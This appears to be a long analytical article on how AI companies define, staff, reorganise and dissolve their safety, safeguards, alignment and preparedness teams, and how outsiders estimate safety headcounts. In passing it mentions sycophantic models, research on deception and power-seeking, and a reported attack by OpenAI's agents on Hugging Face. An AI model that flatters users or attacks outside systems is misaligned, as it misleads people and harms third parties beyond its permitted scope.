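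Google DeepMind has filters for particular dangers, judging by its answers to the Future of Life Institute. Outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro received a version without the protections for their own subject that normally run while the model is answering. The institute's index does not name the team that built those protections. The responsibility team tested models for biological risks, which is different work from building protections.

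Meta's framework of April 2026 makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for assessing and reducing a model's risks throughout its life. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer. The survey answer suggests that the Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment team does at least some of this work. One reviewer for the index considered Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

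At Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, the team that builds the models also appears to build the safety filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), signed by the Qwen Team, describes a family of models that classify text by safety. Earlier models of this sort usually labeled text only as safe or unsafe, which works badly when customers have different rules. They also had to wait for a complete answer before checking it. According to Alibaba Cloud, one variant of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. The other reads whole conversations, and developers can use it to clean training data or to reward a model for safe answers during training. The same tool can therefore be used as a filter or as part of model training.

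Alibaba's *Model Governance*, which lists what customers may not do with Qwen, forbids promoting terrorism and violence but does not mention biological weapons by name. A customer could reasonably assume that the terrorism ban covers helping someone make one. The page does not show whether Alibaba tests separately for help with biological weapons.

Z.ai's Safety Center handles safety classifiers and jailbreak prevention. According to the index's summary, xAI's risk framework allows the company to limit some functions to trusted users and assigns an "owner" to named risks, but the index lists no team responsible for the framework.

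The people who build filters work in Safeguards at Anthropic, Preparedness at OpenAI, the Safety Center at Z.ai and the model team at Alibaba. Someone comparing the companies by the size of their safety teams would count the first three groups and miss the fourth. Someone searching only for the word "safety" would also miss Anthropic's group, and would miss OpenAI's unless they knew that Preparedness belongs to Safety Systems.

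### What Safeguards covers at Anthropic

Filters are one part of what Anthropic calls Safeguards. According to Anthropic's account of August 2025, the team writes the Usage Policy, the rules for what people may do with Claude. In writing them, it considers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to a person's autonomy. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health then test the model with difficult questions to find where the rules fall short. In one such exercise before the 2024 American election, experts looked for cases where Claude might give outdated voting information, and Anthropic added a banner that sent users to a reliable source.

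The team also influences how Claude learns to behave. It worked with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should answer people who talk about self-harm, and passed what it learned to the staff who train the model. They wanted Claude not to misread these people or refuse to talk to them. The invented company's model trainers do the same kind of work.

Before a release, Anthropic's Safeguards team tests whether a model follows the Usage Policy and whether it could help someone with cyberattacks or weapons. To test for bias, staff give the model political prompts from opposing viewpoints and compare the answers for accuracy and completeness. They also check whether mentioning a person's race, gender or religion changes the answers to questions about jobs or healthcare. Safeguards covers both bias and nuclear weapons, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute promised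 not to focus on bias when it changed its name.

When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer before its launch, the team concluded that spammers could use it to produce and send more spam. Staff then built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before releasing it. After a release, the team condenses interactions into short summaries and looks for patterns across an account, which can reveal an automated propaganda campaign that would not be noticeable from any single message. Staff also watch hacker forums and social media for people discussing misuse of the model.

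Anthropic's job listings apply the label even more broadly. Its *Privacy Research Engineer, Safeguards* designs training methods that protect private data and audits how the company uses data in its models, which most people would file under responsible AI or security. A product manager listing describes the team's task as protecting users from the risks of powerful AI and also from "ethical, technical, and social risks" of generative AI.

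The Safeguards Research Team, which Mrinank Sharma led when Anthropic announced it, is narrower. Sharma and nine colleagues planned to work on defences against jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring for both misuse and misaligned models. The rest of Safeguards would build and run the protections, maintain the rules for users, and quickly show the researchers whether their ideas worked in practice. The hiring post describes Safeguards as focused on "present day and near future harms", which fits jailbreaks better than the study of misaligned models.

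Sharma's work at the company reportedly ranged from defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Bioterrorism is a safety problem under even the narrowest definition of the field, while sycophancy is one only under a wider definition, or if it signals a deeper fault in how models learn. Sycophancy needs no attacker, often breaks no rule, and may please the user. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update worldwide because the model was too agreeable, and in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute it gave this as an example of its ability to respond to incidents. A problem assigned to a safeguards researcher at one company could therefore appear in the records of on-call staff at another.

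Sharma resigned in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, but Anthropic was still using the label on 21 August 2026, when it updated the listing *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025). A headcount of Safeguards at Anthropic would combine at least five rows of the invented company's table (evaluation, safeguards engineering, trust and safety, responsible AI and some of the model training), so a reader could learn little from it about any one of them.

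### Alignment, responsibility and trust

"Alignment" has a fairly stable meaning at Anthropic, where it names a research team. Its meaning is less clear at OpenAI. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its technical safety research comes under Johannes Heidecke, who leads Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who leads Alignment. It listed eight subteams and projects, including "alignment evaluations" and "automating alignment", without saying which of the two leaders is responsible for each.

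In June 2026, OpenAI's careers site listed the job *Researcher, Misalignment Research* under Safety Systems, not under Glaese, where one would expect the study of misaligned models to be. The researcher builds demonstrations of how an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with people's wellbeing, then turns them into repeatable tests for deception and power-seeking. The team also tries to break whole products under extreme conditions and studies why protections fail. Counting only OpenAI's Alignment team would leave all of these people out. The listing for the Safety Systems engineering job presents the department as the successor to years of "practical alignment work", which seems to mean getting released products to behave well.

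Google DeepMind's safety team plans for misuse and misalignment in one document, a research agenda published in April 2025 for AI that could match highly skilled people. According to the index's summary, the agenda separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on technical answers to the first two. Against misalignment, it proposes that developers try to make the model itself trustworthy and also put security measures around it in case that fails. At Anthropic, Safeguards would handle most of the work on misuse, and a security team could plausibly build much of the security around the model.

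Meta uses "alignment" in the title of a role with executive authority. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether a model needs further testing or more protection, or can go ahead, though deployment also needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director could make this decision without doing any alignment research. Alibaba's governance page uses "Safety & Alignment" as a heading for four phases of a model's life, from designing the algorithm to generating content, so nearly everyone who works on Qwen would fall under it.

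An alignment researcher who moved from Anthropic to Meta might keep "alignment" in their job title but find that colleagues expected them to write release reports.

"Responsibility" varies even more. At Google it covered a team that worked on ethics, product review and testing for weapons risks. At Anthropic the word appears in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, and in the title of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or deploy a model based on risk assessments. The chief executive makes the final judgement on whether those assessments are adequate. The officer is concerned mainly with severe risks from more capable models, which is a different job from that of Google's ethics reviewers.

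Alibaba uses "responsibility" to describe its customers' obligations. The "AI Model Safety & Responsibility" section of its page lists what customers may not do and says that responsibility always rests with the people and organisations who deploy the model. A doctor who relies on Qwen for a diagnosis, for example, must have a qualified person check the answer. In Google's team name, by contrast, the word means that the company takes responsibility for what it makes.

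"Trust" usually appears with "safety" in team names. Anthropic's listing for a privacy job places it in a department called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", with the older name in brackets, though the job involves designing training algorithms. Google has a central Trust and Safety team, and it also had a Trust & Compliance Council. An earlier version of DeepMind's framework listed that council, the AGI Safety Council, and the Responsibility and Safety Council as bodies that might approve the response when a model reached a dangerous capability, which appears to be a single decision. The current version leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and the index criticises it for not making clear who can halt a release.

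### Alibaba's two layers

The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a "two-layered safety strategy", in which both the team that makes the Qwen models and the company's security team work on safety. Some of the evidence supports this. The Qwen Team builds Qwen3Guard, and Alibaba Cloud sells a filtering service called AI Guardrails that runs on it. If the security team operates that service, it uses the Qwen Team's work, but Alibaba's governance page doesn't mention either team.

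That page describes checks, human reviewers, and penalties for customers who break the rules. Oddly, according to the page, "the Qwen model may investigate", issue warnings, limit accounts or take legal action. Presumably Alibaba's staff do these things, but the page does not identify which staff.

The index also gives less evidence of a safety team at Alibaba than its summary suggests. It reports that reviewers slightly raised the safety framework grades of Alibaba and Z.ai because both had dedicated safety teams. But in its evidence on safety culture, Z.ai's entry describes the Safety Center, while Alibaba's says only "not applicable". Alibaba did not return the survey, so the index has no statement from the company about a team either. Alibaba has signed a Chinese commitment that asks companies to appoint a leader for AI safety and security and to set up specialised teams, but this is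 only a promise to do so, and the index treats the commitment as reference material.

Neither layer would look like an AI safety team on Alibaba's organization chart. The first consists of model developers, and the second is a security department whose name doesn't indicate that it works on AI. Counting safety staff by team name would give zero, while counting them by task might give a substantial number but would require Alibaba's help.

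### xAI and the claim that safety is everyone's job

The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot. The index's reviewers also criticised xAI's testing. They found no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

xAI once had people responsible for safety. According to Nolan's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left in February 2026, led both research and safety. That same week, Musk reorganised xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, a video product called Imagine, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). An anonymous former employee told The Verge, in *What's behind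 the mass exodus at xAI?*, that xAI had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained. Given the source, the account needs some caution, but it is consistent with the new structure.

Musk replied to those reports in February, before the index came out in July. A news post by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC quotes him as writing on X that "everyone's job is safety". He gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies that make safe products without a large, separate safety department.

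The argument has some merit. A company can do safety work without calling it that, as Alibaba does, and engineers who own a problem may take it more seriously than a distant department would. xAI's published risk framework does assign particular risks to particular people. But if safety is everyone's job, the work should still be visible in the results, and the reviewers found gaps in xAI's testing as well as in its organisation chart. Tesla's cars also have to meet legal safety standards and undergo independent crash tests, which makes up for a good deal if the company has no safety department.

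Job titles don't help much either. xAI's listing for a *Manager, Safety Operations*, which has since closed, placed the job under Operations in Bastrop, Texas. From the title and department, the job could have involved either dangerous chatbot answers or accidents on a building site.

"No evidence" is also a weaker finding than "no team". The institute acknowledges that it depends mainly on what companies choose to publish and can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI could easily have corrected the record by answering the survey, as it had for earlier editions of the index, but this time it didn't respond.

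## Teams renamed, moved or dissolved

When an AI company reportedly lets its safety team go, as xAI did, the report can describe very different events. The company may have dismissed everyone and stopped the work, or it may have given the same people a new manager and a new name. Journalists tend to write "disbanded" in both cases, and companies tend to reply that they care about safety as much as ever. Five questions help to tell the cases apart:

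1. Did the people stay at the company?
2. Did the task continue, whoever does it now?
3. Who do the people doing it report to?
4. Did they keep their resources, such as staff, computing power and access to unreleased models?
5. Did they keep their say over releases?

None of the questions is about the team's name. A company can truthfully give a reassuring answer to one of them and leave the rest unanswered. Suppose the invented company broke up its 40-person evaluation team and spread the evaluators among the groups that train its models. If they all went on testing, the total under the widest definition would stay at 760. But if nobody inherited the team's power to hold back a release, the count by authority would fall from 40 to zero. The company could then accurately tell the press that "the work continues" without mentioning the lost authority.

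### OpenAI's teams in 2023 and 2024

Most of the reported cases come from OpenAI. Dave Willner, who led its trust and safety team, stepped down in July 2023. By December, the company had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the whole division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item based on reporting by The Information. Safety Systems would work on releasing advanced models safely, Superalignment on aligning systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of new models. Superalignment was not really a replacement, since OpenAI had announced it earlier that year.

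None of the three descriptions covers the ordinary work of trust and safety. ChatGPT still had rules for its users, so someone must have kept enforcing them, most likely in Safety Systems. It is unclear what happened to Willner's staff and their budget, or whether they had any influence over launches.

Superalignment had a more distant task. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described it as solving the alignment problem before anyone built a system that was both dangerous and uncontrollable. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately.

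Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it probably includes people outside Superalignment, so it doesn't show how many members of that team stayed.

OpenAI continued Superalignment's work in some form after the team was dissolved. Co-founder John Schulman led alignment work until he left for Anthropic in August 2024, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics of AI. In 2026 the company had an Alignment team, and the safety projects it listed for the Future of Life Institute included "automating alignment", which sounds much like Superalignment's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research. Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, so it probably never had a say over releases.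 Accounts of the dissolution do not make clear who the remaining researchers reported to in the summer of 2024.

Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The departure of both leaders is some evidence for this, especially since Leike publicly criticised the company when he left. The dissolution alone is weaker evidence, because in May 2024 OpenAI still had the Preparedness team, which was dedicated to catastrophic risk.

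A smaller team called AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage said part of the work would pass to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

Work that moves to an economist's department may continue but drop out of a count of safety staff, because few people would look for it there. Research into AI's effects on employment could be a safety function under the wide definition if it aimed to reduce harm, but under the narrow one it would not have counted even before the move. The reporting line also matters more for a team of advisers than for one that builds filters, because advice has little effect if nobody senior reads it. It is unclear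 whether anyone inherited Brundage's access to OpenAI's leaders.

### Two descriptions of Mission Alignment

On 25 September 2024, a month before AGI Readiness ended, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam took the new title of "chief futurist".

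The technology newsletter Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created its mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, instead used OpenAI's description of a team that worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". These are different jobs, since promoting a mission involves talking to colleagues and the public, and perhaps objecting when a decision seems to depart from it, while aligning AI systems with human values involves training and testing models.

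The name Mission Alignment fits either job, because managers also speak of aligning a company with its mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls the team the successor to Superalignment, while Gizmodo wrote only that it seems to have been. The names make the link plausible, but it looks doubtful given the teams' size and resources, because OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of its computing power, and seven people promoting a mission would need hardly any.

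Platformer's description seems closer to the truth. Seven people could have contributed to keeping OpenAI's models aligned with human values, but they could not have done it all themselves. "Chief futurist" is also an odd next job for the head of a technical research team. If Platformer is right, OpenAI lost little or no alignment research when it closed the team, and anyone who counted alignment staff by looking for the word "alignment" counted seven people too many. If OpenAI's description is right, the closure broke up a team of seven safety researchers.

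OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that the former members had new roles, but it is unclear whether those roles involve safety. Achiam resigned in July 2026, according to Gizmodo, about five months after becoming chief futurist.

### Safety moves into research at OpenAI

In the same week that Achiam resigned, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, according to Wired. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey had listed Heidecke and Glaese as the two leaders of technical safety research.

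Chen wrote that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. He told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Critics believe a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product, according to The Next Web.

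So Chen expected safety staff to gain influence over releases, and his critics expected them to lose it. It is less disputed that the safety teams kept their tasks, at least formally, and lost their leader. It is unclear whether their resources changed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at the company, also left in July. It cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models was "messy".

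### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness was the last of the three teams from December 2023 whose fate was publicly debated. OpenAI set it up to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Its first Preparedness Framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team in July 2024. By April 2025 he had stepped down and announced that he was now an intern and building software again, according to Obsolete. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026.

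In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The timing looked bad because, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days earlier. Dent (2026) repeated the Financial Times' account in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

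ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Next Web received the same statement and put it at the top of its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), adding that it should have asked for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the arrangement the newspaper described was not in dispute.

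The two sides therefore largely agree about who does what. A senior person is responsible for each kind of risk, the work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro has stayed at OpenAI and now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. He is presumably one of the research leaders mentioned in the company's statement. If so, he has gone from being responsible for every risk on the team's list to being responsible for one.

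The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the Preparedness staff still form a team. If a team needs its own manager, the Financial Times has the better case. Jain runs all of Safety Systems, and in its statement OpenAI mentions nobody between her and the research leaders who is responsible for Preparedness as a whole. But OpenAI was still advertising jobs on the Preparedness team in August, and its job descriptions had already placed the team inside Safety Systems before the dispute. A team can also survive for a while without its own head, as Preparedness did for most of a year if nobody held the post between Quiñonero Candela's departure and Scandinaro's arrival.

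Where the senior decision-makers sit may also still be in dispute, despite The Next Web's note. The original article said that decisions now lay with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product", while OpenAI's statement places them under the head of safety. The Financial Times' phrase "existing teams" could mean either. A cyber specialist could report to the manager of a coding product, who has a launch date to meet, or to Jain, whose job is safety but whose own boss also runs research.

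The team's task may also have shrunk, though probably not in July. The first framework covered persuasion, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons, which are all missing from the three fields in OpenAI's statement. The narrowing may well date from April 2025, when the company published a second version of the framework. That change would have altered the team's work but not its name or its place on the organisation chart, and it attracted much less attention than the report of July's reorganisation.

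The Next Web argued that no single team now sees the whole picture. This could matter for risks that span fields, such as a model breaking into a laboratory's computers to obtain data on a pathogen. A cyber specialist and a biologist might each assume the other had tested for it. But a separate team can become the place where warnings "go to be filed", as the same article put it, and specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner.

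OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August because of what the model might do in cyberattacks. So someone was still testing for dangerous capabilities, and someone still had the power to slow a model down. When The Next Web's article appeared, OpenAI had not said who made the decision.

The Next Web also wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned that call", which probably overstates the team's power. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews risks and advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. The group seems to have outlasted the reorganisation. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired addressed an open letter to the group and several other bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive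 information, not for raising concerns.

If Preparedness mainly supplied evidence to the advisory group, its members could lose their team and keep the same influence over releases, provided their results still reach the group as before, which outsiders can't check.

### Google moves its responsibility staff

Google has moved people who work on AI responsibility at least three times since the start of 2024. The first time, it split its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people in the same month that the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left that role. According to OODA Loop, a spokesperson told Wired that 90 percent of the team had moved to Trust and Safety and that the rest would stay where they were. Employees who spoke to Wired knew of no layoffs.

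Trust and Safety belonged to the same division, global affairs, so the top leadership stayed the same, but the immediate colleagues changed. Trust and Safety deals mostly with users' conduct, while the Responsible Innovation team had reviewed the conduct of other teams at Google. It is unclear whether the 27 people kept reviewing other teams' products after they moved.

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". It said such changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer.

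Two years later Google moved a responsibility team in the other direction. In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced changes to Google DeepMind's teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* and presented them as a way to speed up the company's AI work. Some employees saw the changes as a further loss of independence for the laboratory, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that the responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. She had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to the Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned to complete the move in early September.

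The team tests models for weapons risks and studies chatbots' effects on users. Members told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to move to research groups instead. DIGITIMES also mentions a worry that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

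Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice president who leads the team, responded to these concerns by saying that its remit would not change and it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing infrastructure and its current number of staff. She also said that publishing research outside the company would remain important and continue to be supported. The Russian technology site iXBT reports her assurances in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), along with Google's reason for the move, which was to bring together its AI safety and responsibility teams and strengthen their influence on models and products.

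King addressed the people, the task and the resources, which is more than OpenAI did in any of its cases, but she was describing what would happen after a move that had not yet taken place. Her promise about staff numbers covers only the team's size, so Google could keep it even if chatbot researchers replaced every tester for nuclear risks. Her promise about publication is easier to check, because outsiders can count the papers. Access is the hardest to check, because a tester may have formal permission to use an unreleased model and still learn about it a week too late to change anything.

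Google's reason is partly plausible. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, the move puts the testers in the same division as that group, where Google said in 2024 that it was investing in tests of AI models. The two teams could share tools and avoid duplicating work. It is harder to see how leaving DeepMind would strengthen the testers' influence on its models, since Google moved Responsible AI staff into DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to the models.

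The team may gain one kind of independence and lose another. The testers will no longer work for the laboratory whose models they judge, which in principle makes it easier for them to report bad results. But their new division's job is to defend Google's interests before governments, so it has its own reasons to dislike a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. Google's staff feared for their independence and complained about becoming too distant from the people who build the models. Two months earlier, critics of OpenAI had also feared for its safety teams' independence, but they complained that those teams were too close to the people who build the models.

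None of King's reported assurances is about releases. The published rules don't clarify much either, because Google DeepMind's current framework leaves decisions about dangerous capabilities to an unspecified "governance function". It is unclear how much say the testers had in releases before the move, if any.

Accounts of the move mention only the responsibility team leaving DeepMind, so the AGI Safety and Alignment team and the interpretability researchers presumably stayed. That would separate the people who study misaligned models from those who test for weapons risks. At OpenAI, the people who do these two kinds of work now all work under Glaese.

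### Meta and Anthropic

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information first reported. Most members joined the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI.

Most of the team stayed at Meta, under new managers responsible for products or infrastructure. It is less clear whether they kept doing the same work. A fairness specialist in a product group might spend the week measuring whether an image generator treats people of different races alike, or fixing whatever is holding up the launch. Meta's statement is consistent with either. By 2026 the company had a team called Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment, whose name suggests it focuses more on severe risks than on fairness. Nothing public indicates whether anyone from the 2023 team works there.

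The evidence at Anthropic suggests little beyond a change of name. Its department is called "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", and the words in brackets may be the team's former name. They could also be there to help applicants from social networks recognise the work, and the name doesn't include a date for any change. If Anthropic did rename the team, it also widened the work or brought in other groups, because Safeguards now includes privacy research and tests for weapons risks. An outsider who saw only the new name would probably think the team was new.

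### The answers side by side

The table applies the five questions to the main cases. "Promised" means the company has said so but nobody outside it has confirmed it, and "unclear" means the public accounts contain no answer.

| Case | People | Task | New reporting line | Resources | Say over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Trust and Safety, 2023 | leader left, others unclear | presumably continued | unclear | unclear | unclear |
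| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | both leaders left, others unclear | continued in part | unclear | unclear | probably never had one |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, 2024 | leader left, others reassigned | continued in part | chief economist for part of the work | unclear | probably never had one |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, 2026 | reassigned, leader later left | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| OpenAI Preparedness, 2026 | apparently stayed | continued, divided by risk | head of safety | unclear | unclear |
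| Google Responsible Innovation, 2024 | leader left role, others stayed | unclear | Trust and Safety for 90 percent | unclear | unclear |
| Google responsibility team, 2026 | same number promised | promised | global affairs | promised | unclear |
| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | mostly reassigned | promised | product and infrastructure groups | unclear | unclear |

Reporters find out about people and managers because both appear in memos and on LinkedIn. The last column has no firm answer in any row, partly because of secrecy and partly because nobody can say a team lost its influence over releases without knowing how much it had. Companies rarely explain that while the team exists, so a journalist who asks after the reorganisation usually has to find out how much influence the team had before as well as how much remains.

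The number of safety teams OpenAI has dissolved depends on what is counted. In July 2026 The Next Web listed three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it called Preparedness "the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart", after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, leaving out Mission Alignment. Counting all four, plus the trust and safety division of 2023, gives five. Accepting OpenAI's account of Preparedness and Platformer's description of Mission Alignment would remove those two, leaving Superalignment, AGI Readiness and trust and safety.

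OpenAI also reorganises teams outside safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that the company broke up its robotics team in November 2026. Robotics research went to Chen, and the applied and hardware work went to the company's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI said that robotics remained part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed up progress. Chen had similarly said that moving safety into research would give it more influence.

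The similarity weakens the argument that OpenAI dissolves safety teams because it dislikes safety. Some of these changes probably reflect a general preference for putting specialists into large research and product groups. They could still do harm. A badly judged reorganisation of robotics would delay OpenAI's robots and mostly hurt the company itself, but the same mistake with its tests for biological weapons could mostly hurt people outside the company.

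## Outside estimates of safety headcount

AI companies rarely volunteer how many safety staff they have in total, and reports of reorganisations seldom include the number. Journalists and researchers have therefore estimated it from public profiles, websites, research output and former employees' recollections. Their estimates for OpenAI alone range from 15 to about 200.

### A count from public profiles

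Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, based on what she called a rough estimate. Mint's republished version, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the figures as 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or less than 3.4 percent.

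After the four companies declined to give Olson any staff figures, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. The firm counted by task, looking for people who align AI tools with human values, keep the tools secure, or try to stop them from driving users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also looked among people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

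This broad rule counts alignment researchers and security engineers in the same total. A moderator who closes scammers' accounts would count on a generous reading but not on a strict one. Bug bounty participants usually work for themselves, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000, and they are very unlikely to be full-time safety staff.

Mint acknowledges that the search probably missed some people at each company. Some staff have no public profile, and others describe their work briefly and vaguely, which seems especially likely for someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons. People at Google DeepMind may list their employer as Google. A search can also include the wrong people, such as xAI's safety operations manager in Texas if that job had nothing to do with AI.

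The total of 373 does not show how many safety staff the search missed or how many other people it wrongly included. Suppose the four companies had 500 safety staff among 11,000 people. If the search found 70 percent of them and wrongly included 0.2 percent of everyone else, it would return 350 plus 21, or 371. If the companies had only 300 safety staff, and the search found 90 percent of them but wrongly included 1 percent of everyone else, it would return 270 plus 107, or 377. Both results are close to 373, though the true number is two-thirds higher in the first case than in the second. Wrongly including even 1 percent of other staff has a large effect because they outnumber safety staff by nearly thirty to one.

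OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said it had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company". xAI did not reply.

Anthropic gave the most specific objection. It said Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates the number of people whose day ...", which means Glass.ai missed people who qualify under its own rule. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have settled the matter by giving a number and a definition. The company also said that safety was embedded in all its key teams, but a full-time count deliberately leaves out people who do some safety work alongside other work.

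### How the 373 divide between the companies

Subtracting Anthropic's 119 from the total leaves 254 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short online summary of the column, adds that OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and xAI two or three, but gives no source for either number. If both came from Glass.ai, its count for Google DeepMind would be only about 51. Google DeepMind's responsibility team alone had roughly 90 people five months later, so either Glass.ai missed much of the company's safety staff or the 200 came from somewhere else.

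The figure of 200 has a better source. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has been on OpenAI's board since August 2024, described the company's safety groups during the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. About 200 people work on safety there, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, which reproduces a live blog from The Verge. Kolter's list included the safety systems team, which builds guardrails and runs evaluations; the preparedness and alignment teams; the model policy team, which writes the "model spec" (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave); and other teams that focus on investigations.

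Glass.ai probably found fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. The company complained to Olson that the estimate was too low, yet Kolter, one of its own directors, put the number at 200. OpenAI may have been using a wider definition than Kolter's, but a lower Glass.ai estimate is the simpler explanation. If Glass.ai found 150 people at OpenAI and three at xAI, Google DeepMind would have had about 101, which fits the size of the responsibility team much better.

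The percentages depend on the staff totals, which are also estimates. Intelligibberish's blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees and Anthropic at about 1,500. Kolter's 200 would be 4.4 percent of OpenAI, and Glass.ai's 119 would be 7.9 percent of Anthropic. But the post gives no source for the 1,500, which looks low for a company growing so fast. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, its share would be 4 percent.

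The claim also expanded as people repeated it. Olson was describing four companies, but the blog's title refers to every AI safety researcher, and its opening applies the plane comparison to everyone in the industry who works to prevent catastrophic harm. A broader 2025 count of the field came to about 1,100 people, too many for any airliner in ordinary service.

### A census of safety organisations

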